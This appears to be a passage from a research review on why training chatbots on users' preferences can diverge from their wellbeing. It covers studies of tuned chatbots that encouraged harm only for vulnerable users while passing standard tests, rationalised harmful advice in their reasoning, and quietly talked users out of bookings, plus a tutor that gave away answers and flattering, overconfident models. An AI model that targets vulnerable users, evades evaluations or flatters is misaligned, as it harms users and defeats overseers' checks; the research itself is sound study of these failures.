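In a more worrying experiment in the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harm, rather than all of them. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. The tuned chatbot encouraged harm almost exclusively in the small group and gave normal advice to everyone else. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern when the descriptions didn't mark the vulnerable users as gullible, so any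 cue that separates the groups may be enough. Averages hide this kind of failure well. With 2% vulnerable users, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. The second remedy, using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at the destination, which a developer would find harder to spot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most attempts to train models out of manipulation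 have had mixed success or need cumbersome evaluation, and training for truthful output can reward subtler deception.

When Williams and colleagues had a tuned chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is a problem for any scheme where a judge looks for signs of concern for the user's wellbeing, because tuning can produce those signs without benefiting the user.

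The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows that tuning will teach a model to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would give such feedback. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is plausible, and 2% is a small minority. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't single out vulnerable raters as it can vulnerable users. The result is therefore a stronger warning about training on users' clicks than about training on contractors' comparisons. The experiment included dependence only as a trait that some users had from the start. It didn't measure whether the chatbot made anyone more dependent, and couldn't have done so with two-turn conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried optimising over up to ten turns, but training became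 unstable and harm did not increase much.

### Rewards that cover more of a conversation

A less drastic change is to keep automatic rewards but let them cover more than one reply. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues give each reply a "multiturn-aware reward":

MR(reply) = E[ R*(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation) ].

To estimate the expectation E, the researchers simulate several continuations of the conversation, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. R* scores each finished conversation by adding task success to another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, then subtracting a penalty for length. They tried continuations of one, two and three turns, and two gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

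In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides complete code that also strips out common words, which the user didn't want. The other asks a few questions first. A judge scoring immediate helpfulness preferred the complete code, while the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the questions. This choice seems very similar to the one between the full answer and the hint, and here counting later turns changed which reply scored higher. On document editing, Wu and colleagues found that rewards covering later turns also beat immediate rewards on task performance, length and interactivity.

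They then had 201 online workers write documents with either a tuned or an untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The tuned model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the plain untuned model. None of the workers used a model tuned on immediate rewards, so only the simulations isolate the effect of the longer horizon. The workers rated their satisfaction at the end of a session of about half an hour, so their ratings were also immediate feedback.

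A longer horizon helps only if the final score measures the right outcome. CollabLLM's mathematics task counts a conversation as successful if it ends with a correct solution. A chatbot that gives the student the answer, 11/12, gets full credit regardless of whether the student could solve the problem alone. The reward for interactivity could even harm users if the qualities that make a conversation engaging also make it habit-forming.

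In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor a simulated student, another language model, through mathematics problems in conversations of up to 16 turns. The main reward was how often the student solved the problem after the conversation, which resembles the later outcomes that preference comparisons miss. With that reward alone, the student's solve rate rose by 36 percentage points, compared with 11 for the untuned tutor. But the tuned tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3%, and the student could get credit for copying it because the conversation was still in view when it answered.

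Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a penalty whenever any of several model judges objected to the teaching. At one setting of the penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in only 10.6% of conversations, and the solve rate still rose by 25 points. Judging the teaching from the text alone therefore corrected a flaw in the outcome measure. A better measure would test the student on a new problem on another day, without showing it the conversation, but the simulated student can't retain what it learns because its weights never change. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) covers even less time, rewarding a tutor's message if a model predicts that the student's next turn will be correct.

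Later work mostly improves the training methods. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a way to divide credit among the turns of a conversation. In a mathematics tutoring example, the tutor's first reply received the most credit, which fits the idea that clearing up ambiguity early matters most. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) replaces CollabLLM's fixed conversation logs with live conversations with a simulated user calibrated in advance. *MIMESIS* (2026) also uses a trained user simulator and turns its written thoughts and reactions into feedback on individual replies.

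The quality of the simulated user matters a great deal in training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant against different simulators, in conversations of up to five turns, and then had 283 people compare the results. When the simulator was a model merely told to act like a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, about what chance would give. Training against a simulator tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots raised this to 58%. The role-playing simulator was too cooperative and too tidy, so the assistant's improvement with it did not carry over to real people.

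This should lower confidence in any result that rests on role-played users alone, including the findings of Williams and colleagues. The shopping results are better supported because Liang and colleagues tested them on people. They also checked their simulated judge against the majority preference of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it agreed in all ten, though with so few scenarios the true rate of agreement could still be around 75%. But predicting which shop's service people prefer is far easier than predicting how a year of homework help will change a student, and nobody has validated a simulator for predicting that kind of change.

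### Asking people again two days later

Instead of simulating consequences, researchers can wait for them to occur. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collecting people's later reflections and present BITE, a browser extension they built for this purpose. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about a topic likely to lead to action, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks them to rate the reply and then monitors their Gmail. If an email on the same topic, such as a booking confirmation, shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the conversation again and asks for new ratings.

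Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 69% of the interactions concerned homework. Participants gave both immediate and later ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 and fell in 32 of those. Relevance ratings fell in 36 and rose in 18, so people didn't become harsher about everything. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, and then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

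These are exploratory results from a tiny sample. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five ratings, and the fall in trust (p = 0.045) would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. They also did not train a model on the data. The study does show that people will give such ratings and that the ratings often differ from the first ones. Both are necessary for hindsight feedback from real users to be useful.

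Even so, two days is the furthest that any of these studies got.

| Work | Feedback or reward | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' thumbs | One or two turns |
| Wu and colleagues | Task success, length, interactivity | Up to three simulated turns ahead |
| Suh and colleagues | Model judges' scores for a whole conversation | Up to five turns |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Simulated student's answer, quality of teaching | End of a conversation of up to 16 turns |
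| Liang and colleagues | Comparisons after a simulated purchase | Learning whether the item was suitable |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | People's second ratings (no training) | About two days |

### Proposals to train for wellbeing

In a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Anderson and colleagues argue that training should cover periods of weeks or longer. Their optional wellbeing mode would let users choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The carpenter would pick the concierge and get 11/12. A student who picked the coach would get the hint, with a short reason tied to the student's own goals, and could overrule the coach. This is a decent answer to the objection that some people simply want convenience, because users choose for themselves, but it relies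 on the student not switching to the concierge when they want a quick answer.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, in order of cost. The cheapest is a set of markers that a judge can score on a single reply, such as whether it helps the person tolerate uncertainty or keeps emotional support separate from agreement. These scores are still immediate judgments, but they use better criteria, and the researchers accept that someone must first check that the markers predict outcomes that matter.

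Another approach uses a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Training can then reward each reply by how much it changes that prediction. With potential-based shaping, these extra rewards add up to an amount that doesn't depend on what the chatbot did, so they provide earlier feedback without changing which behaviour is best overall. But the reward must also include the true outcome, which somebody still has to define.

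The hardest signal to collect is a comparison of whole series of conversations by how they ended, for example preferring the one that left the person with less regret. This avoids dividing credit among replies, but it requires following people over time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes a related proposal to turn signs of lost skill in users' own messages into a reward or a constraint.

Anderson and colleagues argue against leaving training unchanged and instructing the chatbot to behave like a coach, as some propose, because a model tuned for approval will still tend to depart from such instructions. The CollabLLM experiments mildly support this. On document editing, telling the untuned model to be proactive raised its interactivity score from 46 to 62, while tuning raised it to as much as 92. In the human study, the instructed model also took more of people's time than the tuned one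 because it asked unnecessary questions.

Nobody has yet trained a chatbot on any of Anderson and colleagues' longer signals and measured users' wellbeing months later. Cost is part of the reason, but perhaps a smaller part than it seems. BITE's participants received between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $5 to $11 for each pair of ratings. At that price, collecting one pair for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost $150,000 to $370,000 in participant payments, which is within the range of an ordinary preference-data contract. The work would take about 3,700 people two weeks. A pair of ratings for one reply contains less information than a ranking of several replies, so a developer might want much more data, but collecting feedback over a two-day horizon still looks affordable.

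Collecting feedback months later is harder, partly because developers replace their models so quickly. Many participants will also drop out, and those who opt in or stay may differ from the people most at risk. These problems make it tempting to use later signals that developers already collect, such as whether users return. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "love" reactions, chosen partly because they correlate with retention.

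Privacy is also harder to protect when follow-up lasts longer. BITE keeps browsing history on the person's own computer and asks permission to share a limited portion of it at each follow-up. To learn whether a chatbot affected someone's grades, friendships or mood, a developer would need far more sensitive records over a much longer period. Anderson and colleagues call for follow-ups that are voluntary and collect as little data as possible, which is sensible but leaves less data for training.

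Credit assignment may be the hardest problem. In the shopping experiments, one conversation led to one purchase. BITE can only infer the link from shared words, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that a matching email doesn't prove the chatbot had any influence. Over a school year, a developer could avoid the problem by randomly assigning students to differently tuned models and comparing their exam results. This would be quite convincing evidence that the tuning caused any difference, but each trial would yield only one comparison, which is enough to choose between two finished models but far too little to train one.

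## Short experiments that record both what people prefer and what helps them

On some tasks, researchers can tell within minutes whether a reply helped. They can ask people which of two replies they prefer, let them use one, and check whether the preferred reply was more useful. This comes close to measuring rho, the toy model's link between appeal and later harm, except that the harm or benefit appears almost immediately.

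### Picking a plan and then following it

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran perhaps the most direct test of this kind in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. In their interface, Planorama, 126 people answered 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions with help from plans written by language models. Each question had two plans, which described the steps without giving any answers. For a question about where the first tsar was born, the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

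Participants saw a question with two plans for answering it and picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed it one step at a time. This prevented a plan from looking helpful just because better problem-solvers chose it. Participants had three minutes, with a calculator for mathematics questions and a search tool for trivia. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

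Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. Different people therefore used the two plans, and a bad plan could look good if skilled people happened to get it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. The chance that a user answers correctly at the first try is

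P(correct) = sigmoid(γ × (θ − β)),

where θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. If γ is 1, a user with a skill of 0.5 has a 62% chance of success when the difficulty is 0 and a 38% chance when it is 1. A similar equation predicts how long correct answers take, and the estimate of β has to fit both accuracy and time. Since both plans belong to the same question, the one with the lower β counts as more helpful.

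The table gives how often each signal identified the more helpful plan. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgment of which plan would help users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent that followed the plans itself | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

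No signal reached 63%. In trivia, the reward models agreed with users' preferences 60% to 66% of the time, so they were clearly better at predicting what people like than what helps them. In mathematics, the two were about equally hard to predict. People also did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the plan they had rejected, so they weren't choosing plans that suited them personally.

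Balepur and colleagues conclude that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for these plans, which is probably too strong. If appeal and helpfulness follow the toy model's bell curve, the chance that the more appealing of two plans is also the more helpful is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between them. Users preferred the more helpful plan about 54% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.12. Keeping the most appealing of 16 plans would then give a small benefit, averaging about 0.2 standard deviations more helpfulness than a plan drawn at random. With only 300 questions, however, the data are also compatible with no correlation or with one of 0.3.

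The true figure may also be higher than the measured one. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the label "more helpful" must sometimes be wrong, and wrong labels pull every score towards 50%. If the label were right 75% of the time, for example, users who really picked the better plan 60% of the time would score only 55%.

### Why people picked the wrong plan

One reason was that users favoured plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. Shorter plans did help people more in trivia, but in mathematics length had no detectable relation to helpfulness. Trivia users also liked plans that repeated words from the question. Five surface features of this kind explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and at most 5% of the variation in how much plans helped them. The same five features explained 37% to 58% of the variation in the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward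 models, so tuning a model on those scores could easily teach it to produce plans that merely look right.

In 129 cases, or 43% of the questions, most users preferred the less helpful plan. Some of these are presumably due to chance, but Balepur and colleagues read all of them and found several recurring problems. One was that some plans had flaws nobody could see by reading them. For example, one trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. The preferred plan tried to find this in one search, which gave one user an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it succeeded.

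Wording also misled people. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, users preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over a plan to find his "major films". Five people typed in the more exciting phrase and landed on a page about *John Carter*. Accuracy was 67% with that plan and 100% with the "major films" plan.

In another problem, users had to find a player's average number of three-pointers per game, given 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point baskets per game. Most users preferred a plan that worked with totals: subtract 60 points of free throws and 150 points of two-pointers from 345, then convert the remaining 135 points into baskets per game. The other plan began by dividing 345 by 15, which leaves a much easier calculation, 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points, or 3 baskets. Both methods are correct, but accuracy was 30% with totals and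 100% with per-game numbers. The advantage of smaller numbers is easy to miss before doing the arithmetic. In a separate review of 100 failed attempts, most failures came from people making mistakes while carrying out a correct step, so checking the plans for correctness wouldn't have prevented them.

Planorama is a demanding test of preferences because users had to predict how a procedure would go before trying it. Someone comparing two finished answers to a factual question may well do better. But a rater comparing a hint with a full answer has to make a similar prediction, and look further ahead.

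The researchers also defined help narrowly, as getting the current answer right and quickly, and did not test whether anyone could solve a similar question alone afterwards. But the user study cost only $4,000, so developers who want this kind of immediate outcome data could afford to collect much more of it.

### Programmers' preferences and their performance

Programming is another area where results arrive quickly. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to work on coding tasks. Some had no AI help, and the others had either autocomplete or a chat window, powered by one of several now-old models. The researchers recorded how fast people finished tasks, how often they accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and how helpful they found the model.

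With the chat versions of Meta's CodeLlama, people finished tasks about 23% faster using the larger model than using the smaller one (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%). Yet participants rated the larger model less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2, and accepted 5% of its autocomplete suggestions compared with 9%. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five, which may explain why they liked it less.

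Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because it comes mostly from one model whose preference and performance rankings differed, and the difference in acceptance rates between the two CodeLlamas was not statistically significant. Programmers both liked GPT-3.5 and worked quickly with it. Whether accepted code remained in the program over the next minute seemed more informative than acceptance rates. Code from the larger CodeLlama was more likely to remain than code from the smaller one, which helped put the models in the right order.

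How well programmers judge code also depends on what they are judging. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), three developers compared each pair of programs. Their majority vote identified the more efficient program 74.9% of the time but the more secure one only 59.7% of the time, although they were more confident about security. They spent an average of nine minutes on such comparisons, so haste probably doesn't explain the errors. Readers can't see the effects of a security flaw until someone exploits it, so it is a decent analogue for a reply's later effects on a user.

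Programmers can even misjudge whether AI speeds them up. The best-known example is a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but they reported a speed-up (*One Developer Is All You Need*, 2026). The slowdown is now out of date, as METR (2026) later estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers this estimate unreliable and thinks it probably understates the speed-up, because many developers now refuse to do some tasks without AI, which keeps those tasks out of the experiment.

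*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, still finds stronger evidence for gains that developers perceive than for gains measured objectively. However, the studies mostly compare having an AI tool with not having one, so they provide little evidence about preference tuning.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In Planorama, what people liked was nearly unrelated to what helped them. Advice about personal conflicts is more worrying, because the same quality that makes people like a reply may also mislead them.

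Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 chat models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

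The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins "unfortunate".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of the Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the community that they were wrong. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot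 that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
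| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had seen sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. But people trusted the sycophantic version 6% to 9% more. A warmer tone made no significant difference to their judgments. People rated a reply more highly when they believed a person had written it, but this belief didn't change how much the reply influenced them.

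In the toy model's terms, this is good evidence that rho is positive for one kind of reply and one kind of outcome. A reward model trained on these participants' ratings would probably favour endorsement, which made people less willing to make amends. But each participant saw only one version, so Cheng and colleagues measured ratings rather than preference comparisons. Participants who saw both replies side by side might find the flattery more obvious, or might enjoy it just as much.

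The size of the effects is also uncertain because the experiments compared approval with disapproval. Part of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic than they would have been with no advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives without taking a side and, in two of its studies, also with one that challenges the user.

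Whether being less willing to apologise is harmful depends on who was at fault. In the imagined conflicts, the community had judged the poster to be wrong, so the sycophantic reply pushed people away from the consensus. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants may have been right, in which case the disapproving chatbot misled them. The live chat therefore shows that a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments in either direction, but not that the sycophantic version made those judgments less accurate.

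Published criticism has focused on the human baseline. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal *Science*, accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that popular Reddit comments and expert replies may not resemble how people respond to each other in real life, where they often flatter too. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is perfect, since people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, but said that their findings held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead. The objection applies to the claim that models flatter more than people do, but not to the three experiments, which compared one chatbot reply with another.

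Meng also calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. The experiments make this plausible, but Cheng and colleagues did not tune a model on the ratings they collected. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is more direct evidence about the effects of such training.

The word "dependence" in the paper's title also needs care, because people can intend to return to something they like without depending on it. After a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, participants said how likely they would be to return. The experiments did not track whether they did, or measure craving or distress when the chatbot was unavailable.

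*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a follow-up that recruited 2,800 people for the same kind of eight-turn conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner labeling the chatbot as sycophantic, and others saw one that also described the harms. The banners changed how people perceived the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Developers may therefore learn little about harm from ratings, which could fall while the effect on users stayed the same.

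### Preferring answers that sound sure

People also like confidence, which can mislead them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied confidence in chat models from 2023. The models rarely expressed doubt unless asked to, and answers they described as certain were wrong 47% of the time on average.

The researchers then had people play a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw a hard question about a country's capital and the beginning of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. Nearly 90% relied on Marvin when the answer began confidently, and about 90% chose to look it up when Marvin sounded unsure. A plain statement that expressed neither confidence nor doubt was as persuasive as a confident one. This matters because most of the models' answers were plain statements.

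In a longer version, people played 50 rounds and learned after each whether they had made a good choice. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. For one group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. That group continued to score worse in the remaining rounds, even though Marvin's confidence was by then a reliable guide. These early errors seem to have made it harder for people to use good information later.

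Zhou and colleagues identified preference tuning as a major source of the overconfidence, and found that human raters in preference datasets were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Later work suggests the problem remains. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others direct. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but all five did the opposite. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

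This bias was quite easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers as a direction, p, and subtracted from each activation h its component along p, leaving h − (p·h)p. After this correction, the reward models preferred direct answers to questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers to questions they had got wrong, which is roughly what one would want. The same method did not reduce sycophancy. It did reduce length bias, but efforts to stop several recent reward models from favouring long answers had already left them penalising correct answers for being wordy.

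Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and found that participants relied heavily on confident answers in every language. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong, with the highest rate, 18%, in Mandarin. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, which largely cancelled out any protection the extra hedging might have given users.

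Whether raters are wrong to dislike hedging depends partly on whether hedges help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to a model's contributions to a joint task. When the researchers hedged only contributions they knew were wrong, people's acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones barely changed. But a real model's uncertainty doesn't match its errors exactly. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 31% of them were on correct contributions, and acceptance of these dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the hedged contributions that were wrong fell less, from 57% to 41%, a change that was not statistically significant.

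A rater who marks down a badly placed hedge may be helping users. But a rater who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether a hedge is well placed, and a general dislike of hedging penalises good and bad hedges alike. The studies separately support each step from raters' preferences to reward models' scores to people's overreliance, but none of them tuned a model on raters' choices and then measured whether its users made more mistakes.

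### Whether a gap would grow with use

The gap between what people like and what helps them in one session could widen, shrink or stay the same over months of use. Much probably depends on whether people learn the results of their choices. Planorama's participants became faster and more accurate as they answered more questions, and someone who keeps landing on the wrong web page has good reason to search differently. Marvin's players also got feedback after every round, but it seems to have left some of them with lasting mistrust rather than better judgment.

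People get much worse feedback on personal advice. A person who never apologises may lose a friend without learning that a different reply from the chatbot would have saved the friendship. Participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for trust and said they were more likely to return to it, so people might use it more often and receive more of the same advice. Or they might get bored of being told they are right. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same chatbots for weeks, count how often they return, and track their friendships.

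## Trials of repeated use: attachment, habit and wellbeing

A single conversation can't show whether people tire of a warm or flattering chatbot or grow attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people talk to the same chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some chatbots were relationship-seeking, meaning they invited a social bond by simulating emotion, talking about themselves and showing personal interest in the user. Others avoided all of this. Participants rated their chatbot after every conversation, so their first impressions, which are roughly what developers collect, can be compared with their opinions a month later.

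### Setting the dose

If a user writes that a presentation at work went badly, a relationship-avoiding chatbot might list ways to prepare for the next one, while a relationship-seeking chatbot might open with "I was hoping to hear how it went!" and describe a time when it felt nervous too. Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary relationship-seeking by degrees, as a drug trial varies a dose.

They used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. Like other language models, it processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, h, called activations. The researchers found another list of the same length, v, known as a steering vector, and added a multiple of it at layer 31:

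h becomes h + λ × v.

The multiplier λ is the dose. When λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

To find v, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply (S) and a relationship-avoiding one (A). Training left the model's own weights alone and adjusted v to lower this loss:

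−log sigmoid( β × [ log(P_v(S) / P_0(S)) − log(P_v(A) / P_0(A)) ] ).

P_0 is the probability that the original model gives a reply, P_v is the probability after adding v, and β is a constant. The loss falls when v makes S more likely and A less likely. On about half the training steps, chosen at random, the program subtracted v and reversed the objective, so that the vector would work in both directions.

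This formula comes from DPO, which tunes a chat model directly on preference comparisons. Steering differs from preference tuning because no person had preferred S to A. The researchers made S the target because it was relationship-seeking, then chose the dose themselves.

Instructing the chatbot to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering it, but users can undo instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, instructed models' scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models' scores changed by less than 0.25 points. In a check with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with the strength of steering, and the replies stayed coherent.

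However, the vector did raise scores on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but people with the warmer chatbots probably also got more agreement and flattery, and the results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### The two trials

The main trial recruited 2,028 adults representative of the UK population. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday and rated how likeable, engaging and helpful it was on scales from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% were still taking part at the end.

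In a second trial, 1,506 people had one session with a chatbot and answered further questions about a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomised the dose within each trial but did not randomise people between trials, so comparisons between doses are much better evidence than comparisons between one conversation and a month of conversations.

The main results pool the two positive doses and compare them with the two negative ones, a wider contrast than the choice between two ordinary assistants. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28.

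| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging (0 to 100) | +7.40 |
| Likeable (0 to 100) | +5.44 |
| Helpful (0 to 100) | +0.22, not significant |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot (0 to 100) | +10.34 |
| Separation distress (0 to 100) | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0 to 100) | +5.83 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant |
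| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

### The first conversation and the twentieth

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two at any point.

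Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers typically train on, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking. Tuning a model on first impressions would therefore favour relationship-seeking more than tuning it on the same people's later opinions.

The evidence supports this, but the early ratings overestimated only the size of the difference. People still found the warm chatbots more engaging after twenty sessions, so tuning on their later ratings would still favor warmth, but a little over a third as strongly. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the difference would have disappeared after about another 12 sessions. Nobody knows whether they would have, since novelty often wears off quickly and then levels out.

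The question developers ask raters may matter as much as when they ask it. On this evidence, raters who judged only helpfulness would have given relationship-seeking almost no advantage, even on the first day. Who answers also matters. The 11-point difference comes from people who had just started using their chatbot, so it may overstate the bias in some real preference data. A ChatGPT user choosing between two replies may have used the product for years and already be tired of its warmth. Paid raters might tire of it too because they read so many replies, although they took no part in the conversations they judge.

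Ratings of the chatbot's appeal peaked at moderate warmth (λ = +0.5) and were lower at +1, where its displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off. A developer who tuned only on such ratings would probably end up with a moderately warm chatbot. This is only slightly reassuring, because attachment also peaked at +0.5.

### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing ratings of the conversations with signs of attachment.

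They measured separation distress, their main sign of wanting, by asking participants how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Distress was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. It also rose over the month for everyone, somewhat faster with the warmer chatbots. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. That is a good time to measure separation distress, but some people may simply have been sorry that a paid and enjoyable study was ending. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, especially if it was relationship-seeking.

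Participants who had repeatedly used relationship-seeking chatbots also scored 5.83 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-exposure trial, the difference was 1.29 points and not significant. This fits the idea that repeated use creates demand, but recency may explain part of the gap, because the repeated-use group answered on its last day of use and the single-exposure group answered a month after its only conversation.

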